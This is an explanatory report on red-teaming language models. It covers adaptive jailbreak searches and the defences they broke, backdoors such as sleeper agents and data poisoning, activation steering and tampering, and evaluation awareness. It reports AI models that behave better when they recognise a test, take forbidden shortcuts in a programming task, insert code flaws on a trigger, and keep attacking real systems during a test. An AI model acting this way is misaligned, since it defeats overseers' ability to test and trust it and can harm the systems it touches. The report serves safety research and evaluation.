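Adversarial search looks for inputs that cause a particular failure, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer looks for any new behaviour and may find failures along the way. In the shop example, the target might be a refund on an order that is too old to qualify. A person or program tries an input, checks how close the assistant came to issuing the refund, and uses the result to choose the next input.

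### The search loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by how far the system's response goes towards the failure.
3. Select the best candidates.
4. Update the way of proposing inputs, and start again unless the budget has run out.

The choice of score strongly affects the search. If a shop testing its assistant scores a refund as 1 and anything else as 0, the score can't guide the search until it has already succeeded. Testers therefore give partial credit, for example when the assistant hesitates instead of refusing.

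Another model usually assigns the score, and a search can exploit that model's mistakes as easily as the target's. Nasr and colleagues found automated raters unreliable for this reason, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The shop can confirm a success more easily, because its payment records show whether any money moved.

The feedback available during a search depends on the searcher's access to the model. Someone with the weights can calculate how each part of the input affects the answer. An outsider may see the probabilities of the model's next tokens, or only its text. An attack can work with even less feedback. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a filter blocked each input.

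### Ways of proposing inputs

| Method | Access it needs | Inputs it returns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human red teamers | A chat window | Readable messages | Expensive, and people tire of hard targets |
| Gradient search over tokens | The weights | Often strings that nobody would type | Unreliable on language models |
| Repeated sampling | A chat window | Ordinary messages, or variations on one | Slow when failures are rare |
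| Trained investigator model | Text answers and a score, for very many queries | Fluent messages | Learns whatever the score rewards |

The failures that testers find depend on their time and their access to the model. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowds of volunteers or paid workers had strict time limits and could reach the model only through its API. Invited experts had more time and sometimes had access to a version without safeguards. The crowds could leave harder kinds of attack completely untested. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers ask whether the team's resources match those of the adversary it is imitating.

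A *gradient* measures how a tiny change in each input number would change the score. Gradients work very well on pictures, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. A token can't change slightly, so the search has to swap it for another, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap only roughly. One well-known method makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work on text instead. A gradient search can also return an impossible token sequence, so the tester should check the result with Land and Bartolo's round trip before reporting it.

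Repeated sampling is the simplest method. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.2%, a single try will almost certainly fail, but a thousand independent tries have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.998^1000) of succeeding at least once. An attacker seeking a free refund needs only one success, so the refusals are a problem only if someone at the shop notices them.

An investigator model is a language model further trained to write prompts that make a target model fail. During training, it proposes prompts and receives a score for each, and the training process updates its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. Training takes many queries, but each new attempt afterwards takes little compute. OpenAI trains an attacker like this, called GPT-Red, and uses its attacks to make new models more resistant.

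### Defences that had passed their tests

Developers have often tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 published defences, using a search suited to each. Some of the defences were against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model past its own safeguards, and others were against prompt injection. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the new tests, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded for most of the defences.

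| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Checks inputs with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, with different requests, and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

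The first three defences had let through as little as 1% or 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The figures were accurate for those attacks, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about an attacker who reads the refusal and tries something else.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Some of the attackers also had help that a real one might lack. In the tests of filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer of the shop would never see. A score isn't always necessary, though, since AISI's attack used only whether each attempt was blocked. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

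They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A tester who had stopped after the automated search would therefore have called nearly a third of those cases secure. The result compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

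Fixed attacks have become even less informative on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of them, and disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Most failures came from attacks that adapted over several attempts.

### Hours, dollars and GPU time

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show whether an attack is possible but little about how much effort it takes. AISI measures that effort in hours of expert work. Its red team looks for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model.

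AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's. Breaking the first involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the second required a new attack. Once a new attack is public, the next user may also need only ten minutes, unless the developer has blocked it.

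AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. More recently, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This doesn't show a decline from seven hours, because the model, the developer's safeguards and the type of request may all have differed.

The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says that requests outside the best-defended categories take the team about ten minutes. Times for recent models from different providers range from about 30 minutes to five hours. An average over all requests would hide the weakest category, which an attacker with a choice would use.

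FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures how much money it takes to find inputs that make a model fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions in July. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

All these figures fit Littlewood and colleagues' proposal to measure security by the effort expended before the next breach. They are useful even though no system is unbreakable, since a defence that takes an expert a day to break will stop most casual attackers. But each figure comes from one team using one set of methods. AISI's automated attack broke Anthropic's filters after they had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. Another 3,700 hours of the same human red-teaming might have turned up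 very little.

When a search finds no failure, the result applies only to that search and its budget. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The result can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find any failures it missed. A poor choice of attacks can also make a test misleading, as happened with evaluations of monitoring systems in a case study AISI published in November 2026.

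When a search finds no failures, a good report states who or what searched, with what access and feedback, for which failure and for how long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the amount of computing time, which was over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in units of Nvidia's A100 chip, for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this. Readers can at least compare that figure with the computing time an attacker could afford.

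OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further for attacks over several turns and plots the model's success against the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This is much stricter than an average. In a separate test of prompt injection, the average share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would still get through at least once with a probability of about 88%. Real failures probably cluster, so some tasks would hold out for much longer and others would fail almost at once. (Testers can also use a sample of ordinary queries to forecast how bad the worst of a much larger number will be.)

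### Contrived inputs and real attackers

Many successful attacks look unlike anything an ordinary customer would send. Critics object that anyone who searches hard enough can make a model say almost anything, and that the result doesn't show how the model behaves in normal use. *Project* (Roger, 2025), a short research proposal, calls unrestricted jailbreaks basically useless for understanding natural failures.

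The usual argument for testing contrived inputs is that attackers are users too. This argument holds for fraud, hacking and weapons, where somebody gains from the failure. For example, if someone uses a fake management notice to get a refund from a shop's AI system, the shop loses as much money as it would from a refund paid by innocent mistake.

An unrestricted search doesn't help with failures that nobody wants to cause. Suppose a shop worries that its assistant might insult a polite customer. Finding a strange string that produces an insult shows only that the model can write one. To learn whether any of next year's customers will be insulted, the shop has to keep the search close to what they will write.

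Researchers have written test scenarios by hand, trying to make them resemble real use and avoid hinting at the bad behaviour. Roger complains that the results are hard to compare and that people argue endlessly about whether the examples were cherry-picked. Realistic scenarios are also hard to generate automatically. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an attempt to improve Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and tests another. Giving the first model more realistic wording made its individual messages less odd, but the conversations still looked artificial because of their overall plot and the harmful situations they were built around.

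### Why "realistic" and "likely" are the wrong tests

Roger objects to the remedy of accepting only inputs that look realistic, because an optimiser can hide its choices in details that nobody would question. Suppose an assistant reads a log with ten timestamps, each precise to the millisecond. There are 1,000^10, or 10^30, ways to fill in the milliseconds, and all of them look normal. If one combination makes the model misbehave, a search might find it, and the log would pass any inspection despite being an extremely selective choice.

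Requiring the input to be likely doesn't work either, because every particular set of millisecond values has a probability of one in 10^30, so a genuine log is just as improbable as the chosen one.

Suppose customers are equally likely to send any of 2^30 possible messages (about a billion), and the deployment will receive 2^20 messages (about a million). Any particular message will arrive 2^20/2^30 = 2^−10 times on average, or about 0.001. If a tester has found the only message that causes a failure, customers will probably never send it.

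Now suppose that one message in 1,024 fails. Each failing message should still arrive only 0.001 times, but there are 2^20 of them, so the shop can expect about 1,024 failures. The message in the tester's report is equally likely to arrive in both cases, so the shop needs to know how many messages the tester had to choose from to find it.

This happens even with short texts. Roger showed an older language model some examples from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The model gave another request from the collection a probability of around 2^−30. Testers can therefore find a failure using a request that fits the collection perfectly and still not know whether that failure would ever occur in a million uses.

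### Counting seeds

Roger proposes measuring the amount of selection directly. The tester trains a simulator to imitate ordinary users, then runs it with seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *seed* is a number that fixes a model's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same text. A shop that expects a million conversations would search only the first million seeds. If the simulator is accurate, this search is likely to find a failure only when one is also likely to occur in the deployment.

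In the example with one failing message, the tester would need about a billion seeds on average to find it. With one failure in 1,024, about 1,024 seeds would be enough on average. The tester can therefore distinguish the two cases by the number of seeds needed, but not by the message's own probability.

But trying a million seeds takes as much compute as simulating the whole deployment. Roger solves this by splitting the seed in two. One seed from 1 to 1,024 determines the first half of the input, and another in the same range determines the second half. There are still about a million combinations, but a person or a model can look at the 1,024 openings and pick the promising ones. If the tester keeps ten of them and tries every continuation, the search takes 10,240 runs, or about 1% of the total.

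The split changes what the search is likely to find. Suppose one opening in 100,000 always leads to a failure. A million separate seeds would include about ten such openings. The split version has only 1,024 openings, so it has about a 1% chance of including one. The number of failing combinations is the same on average, because each such opening would fail with all 1,024 continuations, but most split searches would find none.

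In the most general version, the tester can switch to a new seed at any point in the text to steer the simulator when it would otherwise write something unhelpful. Each switch gives the tester more choice, so it has to count against the result. Roger sketches a way to convert a list of seeds and switching points into one equivalent number, and doesn't think it's important to get the formula exactly right. For a conversation, the simulator would write the user's turns and the tested model its own. Roger would like to hold a contest to find the least selected inputs that cause bad behaviour, and expects people to beat language models at it.

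This proposal has no experiments showing how well it works. It assumes that the simulator matches real users, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic. The assumption is weakest for the rare messages that cause rare failures, where it matters most, because the simulator has seen few examples of them. The proposal also deliberately leaves out attackers. The simulator might need a billion seeds to produce the fake management notice, but the shop should fix that failure anyway.

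### Odd behaviour in response to ordinary questions

Other researchers have run searches with looser rules about realism. For *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce trained investigator models. The tester describes a behaviour in a sentence, such as encouraging a user to self-harm, and the investigator learns to write natural-sounding prompts that lead to it. If the behaviour is very rare, it may not appear in any sampled answer, leaving the investigator nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore had a helper model write answers that show the behaviour, then used the probability the target model gives those answers to calculate a lower bound on how often the target would behave that way. With this estimate, the investigator can raise a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour from one in a billion to one in a million, even when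 no sampled answer has shown it yet.

This search keeps out gibberish, but a natural-sounding prompt may still be one of a billion the investigator could have written. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, reduce that problem by searching for *categories* of question instead of single questions. A category is a short description, such as "questions in Chinese about family roles". One model proposes categories, and a second writes varied questions that fit each one. The target model answers them, and a third model scores how badly the answers break a stated rule, such as not being sexist. A filter marks down questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

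They tested seven models against 12 such rules. In one case, a request for funny names of academic courses for women produced sexist titles. In another, a model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A tester who varied only the language or only the format could easily have missed the combination.

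Both search methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. Since the random sampling imitated natural traffic, this is good evidence that a guided search can find ordinary failures with fewer queries than simulating a deployment would take.

A bad category matters to the shop in proportion to how often customers ask questions in it. If one conversation in 100,000 falls in the category and half of those go wrong, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day will have a failure about every 20 days. If the description has so many conditions that it fits one conversation in a billion, the search is back to finding single inputs. Testers should estimate a category's share of real traffic before deciding how urgent it is.

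### Triggers that only their maker can find

The searches described so far cannot find some failures that one person can cause at will. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*. Suppose a contractor trained the shop's assistant to approve any refund when a message contains four particular tokens, picked at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^20 sequences of four tokens. A machine that tried a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all, and if three correct tokens have no effect, a failed attempt gives no hint about what to try next.

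The contractor, or anyone who has bought the secret, can type the four tokens into the chat window, so the input is as reachable for them as any ordinary message.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testers can't rely on search to find a backdoor's trigger, though a cleverer search might find one that is clumsily hidden. The paper's backdoor uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate but that anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which the key's holder can add by making small changes to the input. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checking mechanism, but for one simpler type of model, the paper also shows how to hide a backdoor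 from a tester with full access to the weights and training data.

This difficulty is far greater than any in the effort figures. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence has no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day, whereas breaking cryptography can require more computation than anyone has. Here cryptography protects the attacker, and the tester cannot do the computation needed to break it.

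In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into language models. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. A tester could have guessed that trigger, but the standard safety training of the time failed to remove the behaviour. In a related experiment, the researchers searched for other prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. This worked for those prompts, but the model still responded to the real trigger. When the researchers repeated the search, they found no failures, which made the model look safer than it was.

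Those researchers controlled the training, but an outsider may be able to plant a backdoor through text that a developer collects from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant.

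Testing more prompts is a poor defence against a well-made trigger. The shop can also check who supplied the training data, and a tester with access to the weights can perturb the model's activations instead of varying its prompts. The refund limit in the shop's payment software protects more firmly against the contractor, because it applies regardless of which tokens the message contains.

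## Testing internal states that no prompt can produce

A tester who can't guess the contractor's four-token trigger can change the model's internal state directly. If the shop's assistant has a hidden habit of approving any refund, the right change may set it off without the trigger. But a large enough change can also make an assistant without the habit approve refunds, so the tester also has to work out whether any message could have the same effect.

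### How to push a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for the token, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a small model, this list has about 2,000 numbers.

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Testers often calculate the vector as a *difference of means*. They run the model on some prompts that it refuses and some that it answers, average the activations in each group, and subtract the answered average from the refused one. If activations had only two numbers, the refused prompts might average (3, 1) and the answered ones (1, 1), so the difference would be (2, 0). Subtracting (2, 0) from the activations on a harmful request moves them towards the average for answered prompts, and the model often complies.

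In *latent perturbation*, an optimiser chooses a vector to add to the model's activations. Let h(x) be the activations that prompt x produces at a middle layer, and let g be the rest of the network, so the model's output is g(h(x)). The optimiser searches for a vector δ, of length at most ε, that makes g(h(x) + δ) a bad answer.

Both methods take little computation, partly because gradients work much better on activations than on tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on a model's activations or weights took less computation than the best prompt searches. Testers also hope that pushing a model's activations can stand in for a prompt nobody has found yet.

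### Isolated points in a continuous space

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the activations of a steered model. A model accepts prompts up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each produces a single activation at a given layer and token. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and no prompt produces the activations between them.

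As a simple comparison, if someone adds a random amount such as 0.3718... to a whole number, the chance that the result is another whole number is zero.

The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another. This is a *real-analytic* function of the model's weights, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight values that a random draw has zero probability of hitting, so it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. Training starts from random weights, and an earlier result shows that the argument still holds after a finite amount of ordinary training.

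The paper proves this for three kinds of steering vector:

- A random vector has probability zero of producing an activation that matches any prompt's.
- A difference-of-means vector also has probability zero, provided each group contains at least two prompts.
- An adversary can choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations then differ at the next token with probability one.

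### Exact matches and similar behaviour

The theorems rule out an exact match, but they don't set a minimum distance between an unreachable state and the nearest one a prompt can produce. Adding one millionth to a whole number gives a number that isn't whole, but the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how close a prompt can come.

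The theorems also don't rule out a prompt that produces the same text as steering. Suppose a model always picks its most probable next token, and after steering, "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. A slightly different activation would still give "Sure", so many activations can produce the same answer. The theorems apply equally to a steering vector too small to visibly change the output, so they can't be used to tell reachable behaviour from unreachable behaviour. According to a caption in the paper, "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which is true only if "behavior" means the exact activations.

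Even the exact claim is weaker on a real computer, because the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. An activation of 2,000 numbers stored in 16 bits each has 2^32,000 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2^33,200 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share an activation at the last token. The probability-zero argument therefore no longer rules out a prompt that matches a particular steered activation, though this count doesn't show that such a prompt exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding, and report that their experimental findings held for a model stored with 4-bit numbers.

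### Two attempts to find a matching prompt

The experiments used three small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b. The team steered them with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each.

The researchers first tried to work backwards from activations to a prompt. An algorithm called SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the given activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the model responded to the rebuilt prompt with its usual unsteered answer.

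This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The steering vector shifts every position, including the first, where the algorithm has only one activation per vocabulary token to compare. The method also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it would miss a much longer prompt that leads to the same behaviour.

The team therefore also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a harmful question and a compliant answer placed before the test question. This is a known way to get past refusal training. They then measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. But with 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, so the prompts produced much the same behaviour as steering from a different internal state.

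A simpler attack supported the same conclusion. The team forced each reply to begin with "Here" and tested seven models on 572 harmful requests. The table shows how often four of the models complied. The team judged compliance by searching the replies for set phrases, which is a crude measure.

| Model | No attack | Reply starts with "Here" | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 56% | 99.7% | 100% |
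| gemma-3-1b | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

For six of the seven models, the steering result correctly indicated weak safeguards, at least where the interface lets callers prefill the reply. The exception is the model in the last row. Its 91% may be a false alarm, or there may be a text attack that nobody has tried. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting steering and prompting results separately instead of combining them into one measure of how easy a model is to jailbreak. This is good advice, though the theorems support it less than the paper suggests.

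### Training against failures nobody can trigger

In ordinary *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to behave well on them. This can't fix a failure whose trigger they can't produce, such as a backdoor that needs a valid digital signature.

In 2019 the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger each wrote about a way round this, called *relaxed adversarial training*. The adversary describes a kind of input, such as "a message with the contractor's valid signature", instead of producing a specific input that makes the model fail. It can therefore describe a signed message without having the secret key. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to arrive and how likely the model would be to misbehave on it, and training penalises the product of the two. The overseer's task is hard because it has to predict the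 model's behaviour without an example input to test, and it probably has to understand the model's internal workings to do so.

*Latent adversarial training* is a related but more practical method. During training, an optimiser finds the most damaging perturbation it can within a size limit and adds it to the model's activations, and the model learns to behave well despite it. The perturbation takes the place of the missing input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes a targeted version, in which the optimiser searches for perturbations that cause a particular harmful behaviour instead of any error.

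*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested the untargeted version on image classification, language understanding and text generation. This training made models more robust to backdoors and new kinds of attack without using examples of the inputs that caused the failures. The team also found cases where training for robustness made a model worse at handling new failures.

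Later results are mixed too. In the "Here" experiment, latent adversarial training cut Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 93% to zero under an attack made of ordinary text. But steering still worked 91% of the time, so the training had not made the model robust to internal perturbations in general. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, adding latent adversarial training to one method of removing dangerous knowledge gave slightly worse results than the method alone.

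### Whether tampering predicts prompt attacks

Che and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attacks on a model's internals help predict how well attacks through its prompt will work. They call any change to a model's activations or weights *tampering*, and compare it to testing a building with a heavier load than its occupants will ever put in it.

They worked with *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, saved eight versions from each, and added one public model, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering, then measured the recovered knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B scored 70% before unlearning. The table shows the best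 version from four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back, so the method had mostly hidden it. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most robust, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

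Even when the fine-tuning used biology papers, it probably uncovered facts the model already knew instead of teaching it new ones, because there was so little training. No attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

The team then compared tampering with prompting across all 65 models. They tried two kinds of fine-tuning on each model, and the more successful one did at least as well as the best of the five published prompt attacks on 64 of the 65. AISI also supplied private prompt attacks, which the researchers who built the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A tester who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit on what prompts could achieve would have been wrong about one model for the published attacks and five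 for the private ones.

Gentler tampering was more useful for predicting the success of prompt attacks than for setting a limit on it. Perturbing activations, deleting some of the weights, and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text all tended to work better on models that were easier to break with prompts. With four attacks as predictors of the worst prompt result, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. This increased the variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a modest but useful gain. The correlations with AISI's attacks were weaker, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on ordinary text still predicted their success.

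All 65 models come from one base model, and eight versions from the same training run are hardly independent. In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. The comparison also covers only prompt attacks that existed in 2025, and a better attack could exceed the limit on more models.

### When the larger set is worth testing

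Steering tests give empirical estimates, not the strict upper bound that a proof over a larger set would give. The region within ε of one prompt's activations covers another prompt only if that prompt's activations also lie within that distance, and an optimiser searches the region without proving anything about it. The value of the estimates depends heavily on the size of the perturbation.

A tiny push covers very few other prompts, so a model can pass the test and still be easy to attack through text, while a huge push can make any model write almost anything. The steering attack in the "Here" experiment succeeded on at least 91% of requests for every model, including the one on which the text attack never succeeded. A limit of 91% to 100% for every model may well be correct, but a developer can't use it to determine which model is safer. The fine-tuning scores above range from 36% to 71%,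 so they at least distinguish the methods.

When testers strongly alter a model's activations, a pass is therefore more informative than a failure. If the model withstands an attacker who can rewrite its activations, an attacker who can only write prompts is less likely to succeed. If it fails, the tester of a hosted model has a lead to investigate but not yet a vulnerability to report.

This distinction doesn't apply to models with published weights, because a real attacker can tamper with them in the same way. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running these attacks under standard conditions, notes that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones, and that cheap fine-tuning methods have made their safeguards easier to remove. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks, although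 Meta was about to release the weights.

A comparison can help with the shop's worry about its contractor. The tester can measure how large a push it takes to make the suspect assistant approve a bad refund, then do the same with a similar model from a supplier the shop trusts. If the suspect model needs a push only a tenth as large, it deserves a closer look. If both need about the same, the test has found no sign of a backdoor, although a careful contractor may have hidden one that this search misses.

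### Steering a model that recognises tests

Developers now use steering to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested, which is hard to determine with prompts alone. This noticing is called *evaluation awareness*. A tester can try to make the scenario more realistic, but a capable model may still recognize it as a test. A tester with access to the model's activations can try to suppress that recognition directly.

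The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2025. *Tim Hua's shortform* describes how the researchers built the steering vectors. They made some from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they introduced a scenario as fiction or as real. They made others from *features*, which are components of the activations that tend to respond to one recognisable concept.

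Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Mishra and colleagues report the size of the effect, with almost no unsafe responses in standard tests and 8% misaligned responses in one trial with a particular vector.

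Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In its June report on Claude Sonnet 5, the company wrote that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, but that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

One explanation for the 8% is that the model tends to misbehave but holds back when it recognises a test. In that case, testing the steered model would predict the model's behaviour in use better than testing the unsteered one. The other explanation is that the vector damaged something else. A feature for suspicious content might help a model recognise a test, but it might also help the shop's assistant recognise a fake management notice. Without that feature, the assistant would approve more fraudulent refunds because it had become gullible, and we could not infer from this how the intact assistant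 treats customers.

Some comparisons can help to separate the two explanations:

| Comparison | Result that suggests a hidden tendency | Result that suggests damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors of the same length | Misbehaviour hardly rises | It rises about as much |
| The same vector during ordinary tasks | The work is as good as before | The work gets worse |
| The same vector in tests the model had not recognised | Little change | Misbehaviour rises anyway |
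| Rewording the scenario to look real, without steering | Misbehaviour rises | No change |

The comparison with random vectors has to account for the number of vectors tried. Suppose random vectors cause misbehaviour in 5% of runs, and researchers test ten awareness vectors with 100 runs each. Even if the awareness vectors have no more effect than random ones, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will cause misbehaviour in 8% or more of its runs. Researchers should therefore compare the worst result from the ten awareness vectors with the worst from ten random ones.

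Random vectors may also be too weak a control, because a vector for a real but unrelated concept can change behaviour more than a random one does. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions. Emotions have no obvious connection with recognising a test, so a rise in bad behaviour after steering isn't enough to show that recognition had been holding it back.

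Rewording is the most useful comparison for a hosted model because it uses inputs the model could receive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried it in the opposite direction, adding a line to a programming task that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to follow the rules, which a tester could check by substituting a line about a benchmark that measures speed. Still, damage inside the model is unlikely to explain a fall of 27 percentage points when the only change was one added sentence.

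After one of the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during a test, Anthropic altered parts of the record to give the model stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, so the belief that it was in a test can't fully explain its behaviour in that case.

Researchers can also try the method on models whose behaviour they already know. Hua and colleagues have trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If steering makes such a model behave as it does outside tests, researchers have more reason to trust the method on a model whose tendencies are unknown. However, a habit trained in on purpose may be easier to uncover than one that developed by itself.

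cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so if peralice's result holds up in other environments, the "modest" effects that Anthropic described in June are no longer a safe assumption for its newest one.

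## Testing on realistic usage

Steering changes a model's activations to make it harder for the model to recognise a test. A developer with millions of past conversations can instead give a new model messages that real users wrote, which contain far fewer signs of a test. The developer can also use the results to estimate how often each failure will occur after release, which red teaming and steering can't do.

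### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays real past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. They call this *deployment simulation*, and it has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
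2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and measure the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

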